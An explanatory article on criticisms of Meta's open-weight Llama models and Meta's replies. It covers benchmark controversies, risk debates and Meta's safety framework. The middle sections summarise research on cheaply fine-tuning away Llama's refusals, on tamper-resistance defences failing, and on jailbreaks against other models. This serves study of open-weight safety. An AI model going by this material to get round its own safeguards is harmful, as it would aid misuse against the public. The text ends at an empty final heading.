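# Criticisms of Meta's open-weight Llama releases under Ahmad Al-Dahle, and Meta's replies

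## The Llama releases and Al-Dahle's part in them

Llama is a family of large language models, which are AI systems that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, introduced the first Llama in February 2023. Since July 2023, it has let the public download Llama models for free and run them on their own computers. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a former Apple executive, led Meta's generative AI group through the releases from Llama 2 to Llama 4 and left for Airbnb in January 2026.

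Meta released Llama's weights for download, while its main American rivals kept their best models on their own servers. Critics say that anyone can strip the safety training out of a downloaded model at little cost, that Meta cannot take a model back once people misuse it, and that Meta calls Llama open source although its license does not meet the usual definition.

### What an open-weight release is

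A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them. During training, a program hides the next word of a passage, has the model guess it, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right word more likely. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned, from grammar to chemistry. The code that runs a model is short by comparison and fairly standard, so anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

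Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a much smaller set of examples. It changes how the model behaves without the expense of building a new one. A law firm can fine-tune a model on its own documents to get a legal assistant. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone else with the weights can fine-tune it again to remove those refusals, which is the basis of the criticism about safety training.

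Most people use a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), while the model runs on the developer's machines. The developer can log requests, block some of them, close an account or replace the model with a corrected one overnight. Nolan (2026) explains in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that when Meta releases weights, anyone can download, inspect and modify the model. Users can then run it wherever they like, and Meta does not see what they ask and cannot turn it off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the license says. Meta and Al-Dahle prefer the term "open source", which critics dispute because of the conditions in the license.

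### From a leak to a policy

Meta was cautious with the first Llama, offering it only to researchers who applied for access, with no commercial license. Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, links these terms to Galactica, a chatbot trained on scientific texts that Meta's research lab, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), put online in November 2022. Galactica invented research papers, scientists were appalled, and the lab took it down after three days.

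The restriction failed within weeks, when somebody leaked the full model. It spread through the forum 4chan and AI communities while Meta sent takedown requests. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to criticize the release and warn of fraud and malware. But the leak also showed how many developers wanted a capable model that they could run and alter themselves. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Goldman that people were writing in to say the company had to open the model.

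Meta's leaders argued over the next version in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, wanted a wide release. They argued that outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, and that Meta was far behind. Other executives objected that customers who got used to a free product might never pay for one, and that Meta could face serious legal consequences if somebody used the model for a hacking spree. Al-Dahle recalled that Zuckerberg consulted people on every side. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then said, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use on July 18, 2023. LeCun and Al-Dahle gave these recollections in late 2024, when the release looked like a success, and that may have made their accounts a little neater, but LeCun is clear that Zuckerberg made the decision.

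Soon after the first Llama came out, Zuckerberg assembled a generative AI team from across the company and chose Al-Dahle to lead it. Al-Dahle had joined Meta in 2020 to work on metaverse products. He described the assignment to Goldman as developing state-of-the-art models and getting them into products "at record speed." Airbnb's announcement of his hiring credits him with founding the group, which is compatible with Goldman's account but doesn't mention Zuckerberg. Goldman does not place Al-Dahle on either side of the debate over Llama 2. From 2024 Al-Dahle reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, as LeCun and Pineau did.

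Critics object most to Meta's publishing the weights at all, and for Llama 2 that was Zuckerberg's decision. It seems likely that he also made that decision for the later models while Al-Dahle continued to build them, though the evidence is less direct. Zuckerberg signed the company's main public defense of the policy in July 2024, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, spoke of "a very short line of command."

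Meta released Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, the day Goldman (2024) published *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model*. Llama 3.1 followed in July and included a version with 405 billion weights, which matched or beat the best closed models of the time on several benchmarks. In September Meta added Llama 3.2, which included the first Llama models that could handle images and some small enough for phones. Llama 3.3, a mid-sized text model, came out in December. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. It also announced a third, much larger model, Behemoth, and then repeatedly delayed it.

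### Two cases for giving the models away

Al-Dahle made the case for openness in Meta's *The future of AI* (2024), a post of December 19 that carries his name. Much of it is about adoption. People had downloaded Llama and its derivatives more than 650 million times, twice the figure of three months before, and developers had published over 85,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. These numbers measure use only loosely, since one developer can download the same model many times. They are also inconsistent with later figures from Airbnb, which more than a year afterward put downloads above one billion but derivatives at only "more than 60,000."

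Al-Dahle also wrote that Llama 3.3 performed about as well as the 405-billion-parameter model at a fraction of the running cost, and that Arcee AI's customers had cut their total costs by 47% compared with closed models by fine-tuning Llama on their own data. The post gives no method for calculating that percentage. When Llama 3.3 came out, Al-Dahle had promised a "significantly lower cost" in a message on X, quoted in ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay*.

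Al-Dahle cited Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, as an example of customization and privacy. Block was building Llama into its customer support, and having the model itself let the company adapt it to each task and keep customers' data private. LinkedIn had tested several models for its own purposes and found that Llama performed as well as or better than leading commercial models at a lower cost.

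Al-Dahle's post did not mention misuse or how well the models' refusals hold up. The omission matters because the advantages he listed and the dangers critics point to rest on the same facts. Block can adapt Llama without asking Meta and keep its customer data out of Meta's sight, but a fraudster can also adapt the model freely and keep requests hidden from Meta. One could still argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, and Zuckerberg has argued that open models are safer, but Al-Dahle's post does not address the question. His colleagues' remarks cannot stand in for his own. Manohar Paluri, another vice president in generative AI, and not Al-Dahle, told a conference that same month that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where "we enclose AI" (Hays, 2024).

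In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote more openly about how Meta benefits. Apple and Google control the app stores Meta uses to reach people on their phones, and for years their rules had limited what Meta could build. Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a competitor's closed AI model in the same way. He argued that if Llama became the standard, as the free operating system Linux did for servers, Meta would always have a first-rate model to use, and outsiders would help improve it.

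The other half of the argument is that releasing Llama costs Meta little. OpenAI sells access to its models, so giving them away would reduce its sales. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama therefore "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for closed providers. Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of the data company Databricks, gave Goldman a more strategic explanation, that by giving away the core technology Meta keeps one or two companies from controlling all access to AI.

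Outside opinion was split. Shweta Khajuria, an analyst at Wolfe Research, called the release "a stroke of genius" and thought thousands of outside developers had helped Meta catch up. Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, found it "hard to justify" on economic grounds alone. Meta expected capital spending of up to $40 billion in 2024, and free downloads bring in no direct revenue. Meta's reasoning for open releases also holds only while openness suits the company, so it does not commit Meta to releasing a model it would rather sell or keep to itself.

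### Llama 4 and the end of Al-Dahle's role

Al-Dahle is on record as personally answering only one criticism, which concerned benchmarks rather than safety. Days after the release of Llama 4, an unverified post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by a Meta researcher, alleged that managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the model's training. This would let the model train on the same questions used to score it. Al-Dahle replied on X that the claim was "simply not true and we would never do that", and attributed the uneven quality that users reported to hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly; VentureBeat printed the reply in full. A separate complaint concerned LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place there with a score of 1417,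 according to Gizmodo, but Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out that Meta had entered an unreleased version "optimized for conversationality". Meta told reporters that it was trying out many variants, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid this and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". LMArena's operators wrote in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized, and they changed their policies. When they ranked the released version of Maverick, it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as reported in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

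*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, and 43 including those on the separate leaderboard for vision models. LMArena allowed a few developers to test variants in private and publish only the result they liked. This inflates scores even if nobody cheats in any other way. A model's score reflects its real strength plus some luck in the voting, so the best score among several comparable variants will, on average, be higher than the score of a single entry. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard. They could not see the scores of Meta's private variants, so the size of Meta's advantage remains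 unknown.

LeCun conceded part of the criticism as he was leaving Meta. "Results were fudged a little bit", he told the *Financial Times* in an interview that The Decoder summarized, and he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, reports that Meta later admitted the same. Both statements support the complaint about the leaderboard, but they don't contradict Al-Dahle's denial about test sets. The only evidence against that denial is still the anonymous post.

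LeCun also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and "sidelined the entire GenAI organization." Meta's reorganizations fit that description. In May 2025 Cox split the group in two, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel became co-leaders of AGI Foundations, which kept the Llama models, while Connor Hayes took over the AI products. On June 30 Zuckerberg put all of these teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In his memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, Zuckerberg promised work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2 and named more than a dozen people, but not Al-Dahle.

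In August Meta dissolved AGI Foundations. Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*, citing Bloomberg's account of an internal memo, reports that Wang's own lab took over the large language models, including Llama, and that Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to "strategic MSL initiatives" under Wang. On January 14, 2026, Al-Dahle became Airbnb's chief technology officer. Bloomberg's *Airbnb Hires Meta’s Head of Generative AI as New Tech Chief* (2026) describes him as having most recently led generative AI at Meta, although according to the August memo he had not run the Llama models for about five months. He had left before Meta kept its next major model, Muse Spark, closed that April and returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a set of small models.

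## Removing the safety training from released weights

Critics argue that safety training protects very little once the weights are public. They reason that refusing is a learned behavior, stored in the weights like everything else the model learned, that anyone who holds the weights can change it cheaply, and that the developer can neither see the change nor reverse it. If all of this is true, the model that Meta tested and released is a poor guide to the models that people with bad intentions will run.

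### Where refusal sits

A large model learns chemistry and biology from the text it is first trained on, before safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could in principle erase dangerous knowledge, or it could leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to share it. The difference matters because it is probably easier to undo a model's refusals than to train it on knowledge it lacks.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the AI safety organization FAR.AI gave five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, a multiple-choice exam in biology related to weapons. The questions were harmless in themselves, so the models rarely refused them. Scores rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and barely changed when the researchers removed the safeguards. Meta's training had made the models refuse some requests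 without removing the underlying knowledge.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a 2024 finding by the researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. This helps explain why people can remove the refusals without badly damaging the rest of the model.

### What removal has cost since 2023

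The early measurements are from October 2023, three months after Llama 2 came out. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 chat model to remove its safety training, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor (GPU). The altered model refused five of 520 harmful requests from an existing benchmark. The researchers thought that benchmark had serious weaknesses, so they built a second one, with 783 questions in seven categories of misuse. Meta's original model refused 744 of these (95%), and the altered model refused five. A person read the altered model's answers to the second set because the automatic count only looked for stock phrases of refusal.

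The altered model did no worse on the usual tests, scoring 63% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, against the original's 62%. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported the same outcome in *BadLlama* for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, also for less than $200. Even the unaltered models refused only 35% to 55% of the time when Lermen and colleagues used a simple wording trick. The team kept its altered model, data and exact procedure private.

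By July 2024, Volkov had removed the safety training from the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-weight version in 45 minutes for under $2.50 (*Badllama 3*, 2024). Newer techniques cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. The cost for a model of the larger size appears to have fallen eightyfold in nine months, from $200 to $2.50, but the two figures are not fully comparable because the $200 included preparation that Volkov could reuse. The public did not have to wait for researchers, because someone posted a good copy of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 with its safety training removed within 20 days of the model's release.

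Two things slightly weaken the 2023 and 2024 results. Volkov points out that the main score measures whether a model tries to answer, so a model that answered every request with gibberish would still count as a success. The work also comes from one circle of researchers. Volkov, Rogers-Smith and Ladish all belonged to Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and Volkov presents the 2024 paper as the third in a series.

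Journalists have since got the same result. In May 2026 the *Financial Times*, working with the AI safety group Alice, used a free tool to remove the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, according to the newspaper's article, which The Irish Times reprinted as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Llama 3.3 was a fairly easy target. In the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, its unmodified 70-billion-weight version complied with dangerous requests far more often than the other Llama 3 models did.

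The tool's author told the *Financial Times* that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. These figures are the author's own and cover models from many developers, not only Meta, and one person can account for many downloads. Even so, they show a change beyond the falling price. In 2023, getting a stripped Llama took some skill, and now a person can download one that somebody else has made. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the newspaper that removing safety training once took a more informed and persistent person and is now much easier for the average person.

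### What Meta can see and undo

Meta cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. Lermen and colleagues made this point in 2023, and Meta had learned it that spring, when its takedown requests failed to contain the leak of the first Llama. Meta can train the next model better, but the old files keep working. Llama 3.3 was about 17 months old when the *Financial Times* removed its safety training.

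People remove safety training from released weights largely in public, so critics usually overstate the claim that a developer cannot see the changes. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having no safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Meta can read those labels, but it cannot see the copies that people alter and keep private.

A hosting site can take down altered models, a power Meta lacks. In early October Hugging Face removed one whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. It left up others with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that handing finished ones to everybody is very different. Takedowns might therefore help by making stripped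 models harder for casual users to find, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

### Larger models, and training meant to resist tampering

If removing a model's safeguards makes it more willing to help but no more knowledgeable, then removing them from a more knowledgeable model should make more dangerous help available. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure this by asking each model several hundred dangerous questions and recording the share it agreed to answer, which was typically under 5% with the safeguards in place and up to 95% without them. They multiplied that share by the model's exam score to get a rough estimate of how much dangerous help a person could get from the model. The "safety gap" is the difference between the estimates before and after the safeguards are removed.

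If the smallest and largest Llama models both comply with 5% of harmful requests with their safeguards on and 95% with them removed, multiplying those rates by each model's exam score shows how removal affects them. The small model, which scores 55% on the exam, goes from about 0.03 to 0.52, while the large one, which scores 85%, goes from about 0.04 to 0.81. The two look almost equally harmless with their safeguards on, so a developer who tests only that version would miss most of the difference between them. This is one of the complaints about how Meta tested Llama.

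The gap widened with model size in both families the researchers tested, Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but two families are a small sample. The measure is also indirect, because it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on harmless ones, and a model may well be less accurate on the dangerous ones. The study also qualifies the earlier finding that removing the safeguards does not reduce a model's ability. One removal method left exam scores unchanged but lowered the quality of written answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another method did almost no damage.

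Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to make refusals survive this treatment. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. It rated answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness, taking into account how specific and convincing they were. It counted only altered models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general knowledge test, which mostly addresses the concern that tampering leaves models producing gibberish. For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering pushed the rating above 0.74.

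Five of those models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. The most resistant one lowered the worst rating by 0.12, but hardening had reduced its knowledge score to about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model. When Hossain and colleagues applied seven defenses themselves, none withstood full-strength tampering. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports similar results for two defenses. The success rate of attacks rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, although one defense held up clearly better than the other.

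The defenses did better against a deliberately weakened attack. In the best case, careful tuning lowered the harmfulness rating from 0.56 to 0.07. Even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, so a defense that prevents this would help ordinary developers, but it would not stop someone who is trying to remove them. Larger models seem no safer. In a preliminary test, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached a rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version.

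Hossain and colleagues did not test defenses that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. This approach looks more promising, since safety training does not remove the knowledge. OpenAI used it for its own open-weight models by leaving the dangerous material out of their training data. Ethayarajh doubts that this solves the problem, because a model without knowledge of a danger may be too "naive" to detect when somebody is using it for harm. Another problem is that a lot of knowledge, in computer security for instance, is equally useful to attackers and defenders.

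### Meta's answer, and whom it protects

Meta replies that safety depends on the whole system a developer builds, of which the model is only one part. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, describes two separate programs that developers can put around the model. Llama Guard 3, a fine-tuned Llama, checks users' messages and the model's responses in eight languages and flags harmful content. Prompt Guard checks only inputs. It looks for jailbreaks, which are messages designed to get around a model's safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions to the model hidden in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. Both programs are free, and Meta encourages developers to adapt them.

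Meta's answer is a good one for, say, a clinic that uses Llama 3.1 to build a chatbot for booking appointments and answering questions about medicines. The clinic runs every message through both Llama Guard and Prompt Guard. If a patient asks how to overdose, Llama Guard flags the question and the chatbot gives the response the clinic has chosen, a crisis line and a nurse's number. Prompt Guard screens for attempts to talk the chatbot out of its rules. Both filters are separate programs, so they still help if the clinic unknowingly weakens the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on its own leaflets.

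The filters on a clinic's chatbot would hinder someone who tried to use it to hurt people. But that person could download the same model and run it at home without installing any filters. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore conclude that such filters cannot constrain a malicious user of an open-weight model.

In its post, Meta promises to help developers "protect against potential adversarial users", meaning people who attack a developer's product. That covers a large share of the people who use Llama, since most of them probably use it through another company's product. The critics are worried about someone who has the weights, and Meta answers that concern with a different argument, that Llama adds little to what such a person could already do.

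After the *Financial Times* test of Google and Meta models, Google called the removal of safeguards "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and added that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. That concedes the critics' main point, since testing before launch cannot stop a change made afterward. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company told the newspaper that Meta assesses models before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk it can't reduce. Neither company disputed the result. Alice had not warned either of them before sharing its findings, which may partly explain why they said so little.

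According to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026), Meta's newer Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and is small enough to run on a Mac or a PC with one consumer graphics card. As with Llama, the owner of the machine decides whether any filter runs.

### What a stripped model can do

Removing a model's refusals does not teach it anything new. The removal tool's creator told Stokel-Walker that the software "turns a model into an answering machine", but the answers are still limited by what the model knows. Lermen and colleagues themselves called the potential for misusing the models available at the time limited, and Meta reported that its own tests found Llama 3.1 gave attackers no meaningful help. The removal studies therefore show that Llama's refusals won't stop a determined person, but not that the person can then do serious damage.

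That is less reassuring for more capable models, and open-weight models have become much more capable than Llama was. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in how open-weight models compare.

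Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Zhipu's model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 built by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who had earlier caught the discrepancy in Meta's leaderboard entry. Lambert observed that by October 6, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. But a month is not long, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

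## Misuse, and how much harm a released model adds

The marginal risk of a released model is the harm it makes possible beyond what its users could have done without it. For example, a scammer can use Llama to write a letter that seems to come from a bank, but could also have written one by hand. Only the extra harm counts against the model, which might come from the scammer sending thousands of letters in better English. Meta has defended its releases mainly by appealing to marginal risk, and much of the dispute is about what to compare the model with.

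### The choice of baseline

In March 2024 Meta sent comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency studying open-weight models. Meta proposed comparing these models with older technology and with closed models. Its example was phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious code. Phishing is much older than language models, and Meta argued that a model doesn't necessarily add to the danger, because the harm comes only when somebody acts on the email.

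That argument leaves out scale. Two years later, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* listed writing personalized phishing messages "at massive scale with a high success rate" among the abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe.

Comparing Llama with closed models also partly supports Meta's case, because people can trick closed models into answering harmful requests, and their weights can be stolen or leaked. But the company that runs a closed model can still block a user it catches misusing it.

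A new release looks least harmful when it is compared with other open models. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack with a search engine, 6% with the best open model already available, and 7% with a new one. The new model adds five percentage points over the search engine but only one over the existing model. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds one point, the chance rises by ten points in total, even though no single release looks serious.

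Meta has used different baselines to measure uplift. It compared Llama 3.1 with using the internet alone, but in the 2026 framework it defines an uplift study as one whose control group may also use "existing AI models". The framework covers only harms that people could not bring about without general-purpose AI. A model could therefore help greatly with one of those harms and still show almost no uplift if the control group had a similar model.

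### Zuckerberg's argument that open models are safer

In his July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg distinguished unintentional harm, such as bad medical advice, from intentional harm. He argued that open models should be safer from unintentional harm because many more people can examine them, as has happened with open-source software.

The comparison with software is only partly right. A programmer can find the faulty line in source code and publish a correction, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Meta told the NTIA that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches", but it still thought openness reduced risk overall because outsiders report problems that a closed developer might miss. Meta had logged dozens of bug reports and suggestions after releasing Llama 2. These helped it improve the next generation of models, but did much less for people using the copies already in circulation.

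On intentional harm, Zuckerberg wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so the question is whether a model can cause more harm than information someone could quickly find on Google. This comparison works well for a single fact, such as the toxicity of a chemical, but less well for labor and advice, because a search engine does not suggest what went wrong in a failed attempt or write a thousand different messages to a thousand victims. Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms from public information.

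In a June 2023 letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley compared the first Llama with ChatGPT. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son in trouble who needed money, while Llama wrote it. Llama looked reckless by that comparison, but it added little to what a swindler could write without it. Llama 2, which Meta released the following month, had safety training that the first Llama lacked. Nick Clegg defended that release by saying that Llama 2 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, and he told the BBC that the models Meta was opening were in many ways "quite stupid". That was a reasonable answer in 2023, but it no longer held a year later, when Meta advertised Llama 3.1 as the first open model at the frontier.

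Zuckerberg argued that large institutions would keep small bad actors in check as models became more capable. If everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and companies with more computing power could run more of them. He pointed to Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems catch spammers and fraudsters who have weaker ones.

But Meta owns those networks, so it sees every post and can delete an account at once. A hospital with old software has no such advantage over an attacker, however much computing power the government has, and computing power alone does not stop a disease from spreading. Meta's own framework is more cautious than the letter on this point. If a model becomes very good at finding security flaws, Meta promises to study whether attackers or defenders gain more and to consider giving defenders special access, whereas publishing the weights gives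 them to everyone at the same time.

Zuckerberg's last argument was that keeping models closed would not keep them from a hostile state such as China, because its spies are skilled, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. He said closing models would therefore deny access to American startups and universities but not to China. However, theft takes effort and can fail, and a company can improve its security. The argument also applies only to states capable of stealing a model. A small criminal group probably couldn't steal one from Meta, but it could download one whose weights Meta had published.

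### The Chinese military case

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers, who had described ChatBIT in a paper that June, fine-tuned the model to answer questions on military subjects and intended it to help gather intelligence and support operational decisions.

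Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and broke its acceptable use policy, which binds everyone who accepts the Llama license. It also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then head of Meta's research lab, doubted that the project had achieved much, because the researchers had used only about 100,000 military dialogues.

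Pineau was probably right about the tool. Reuters did not show that the Chinese military had gained anything it could not have built on another model, and Llama's release may have added almost no risk. The case is stronger evidence that the acceptable use policy was ineffective than that the release added harm.

Meta told the NTIA that this policy helps make its releases responsible. Users must agree to it before Meta gives them the model, and they can report violations to the company. To enforce it, Meta has to learn of a violation, identify the person responsible and bring a claim in a court with jurisdiction over them. Even if Meta wins, the weights stay on the violator's computer. Meta could enforce the policy against an American company that used Llama openly in a product, but it has no practical way to enforce it against a Chinese military institute. Someone who gets a copy from a third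 party may never have accepted the terms.

Within days of the report, Meta said it would let US government agencies and contractors use Llama for defense and national security work. Meta's own policy had banned military use, but the company could not enforce that ban against anyone who chose to ignore it.

### Testing what Llama 3.1 added

Meta's best evidence that Llama adds little harm comes from its uplift tests of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In an uplift test, researchers give some people the model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do.

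For the cyberattack study described in the Llama 3 technical report, Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each tried one simulated attack with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Practice on the first attack could have improved results on the second and made Llama look more helpful than it was, so the lack of a clear gain is somewhat reassuring. But with 31 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

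To test whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks, Meta gave pairs of people with little or moderate training six hours to write a fictitious attack plan. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers. Outside specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. Meta reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for either type of weapon.

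A week after the release, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, credited Meta with testing voluntarily but objected that, as far as the group could tell from the technical report, Meta had tested only the version of the model with its safety training intact. The group argued that anyone could remove that training cheaply, so Meta had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system."

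The objection matters because safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. If Llama refused a pair's questions, the pair would have scored no better even if the model contained the answers. The technical report describes the participants, tools and scoring in some detail, but its account of the weapons study does not mention a version of Llama without refusals. This is consistent with the group's charge but does not prove it, because Meta may have used such a version without reporting it. The tests are decent evidence about Llama 3.1 as Meta released it, but much weaker evidence about an altered copy.

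Independent research has been less reassuring. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of the research organization RAND questioned Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three could accurately guide a user through the work. They also argued that AI developers had relied too heavily on the assumption that laboratory skills can only be learned in person, since people without formal training have carried out difficult technical projects from written instructions.

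Brent and McKelvey did not compare people who had the models with people who had only a search engine, and nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory. Their study therefore can't show how much Llama added. It does cast doubt on the idea that such a model is of no use. It also gives Meta a partial defense, since the two closed models did as well as Llama.

The NTIA reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risk.

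### From "not dogmatic" to a formal framework

Meta never promised to release every model. It told the NTIA that "we are not dogmatic in our approach" and gave examples of what it had held back. It had shared Audiobox, which generates speech, with only a small group of researchers because people could use it to impersonate others. It also had not openly released a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta gave business needs as another reason to keep a model closed.

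Meta published the first version of the framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It set out levels of catastrophic risk. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model at the "critical" level, and would not release one at the "high" level unless it could first reduce the danger. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) meant Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. In April 2026 Meta kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed.

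Meta revised the framework the same month. In the list of changes, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". This loosened the "high" level only slightly, since the old version also allowed release once Meta had reduced the risk. The change at the "critical" level is larger. Meta also made one standard stricter. A model's rating used to depend mainly on whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now a model can rate as high risk if it would "substantially contribute" to one. The old wording favored Meta whenever a rival had released a similar model, since Meta's model would then hardly be unique.

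The framework largely addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint, at least on paper. Meta says it typically tests a model before adding safeguards and bases the risk rating on those results. It may also fine-tune a test version to stop refusing requests. For a model it might release openly, Meta commits to training the model further in the dangerous subject to find the most an attacker could get out of it. When Meta checks the safeguards on such a model, it assumes attackers can retrain the model.

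In its cybersecurity tests, for example, Meta starts with fairly simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category counts as moderate risk or lower. Allowing ten attempts makes the test cautious, because a model with only a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each independent try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75% in any category counts provisionally as high risk, and Meta will not deploy it before finishing harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic company network.

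If Meta applies these rules strictly, it should hardly ever release the weights of a high-risk model. It would have to show that the safeguards survive retraining, and no defense in the tampering studies survived a determined attempt to remove it. Whether Meta could release a model would then depend on the model's risk rating without safeguards. But the framework also allows a looser reading. Meta's example of an acceptable result on biological weapons is a model that responds safely to at least 80% of harmful requests, and to at least 40% under a "typical" set of attacks. Meta doesn't specify whether a typical set includes retraining. If it doesn't, a model could pass the test and then be retrained within a day of its release to refuse almost nothing.

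Meta's chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk assign the rating and approve the release, and the framework gives no outsider a veto.

### The return to open weights

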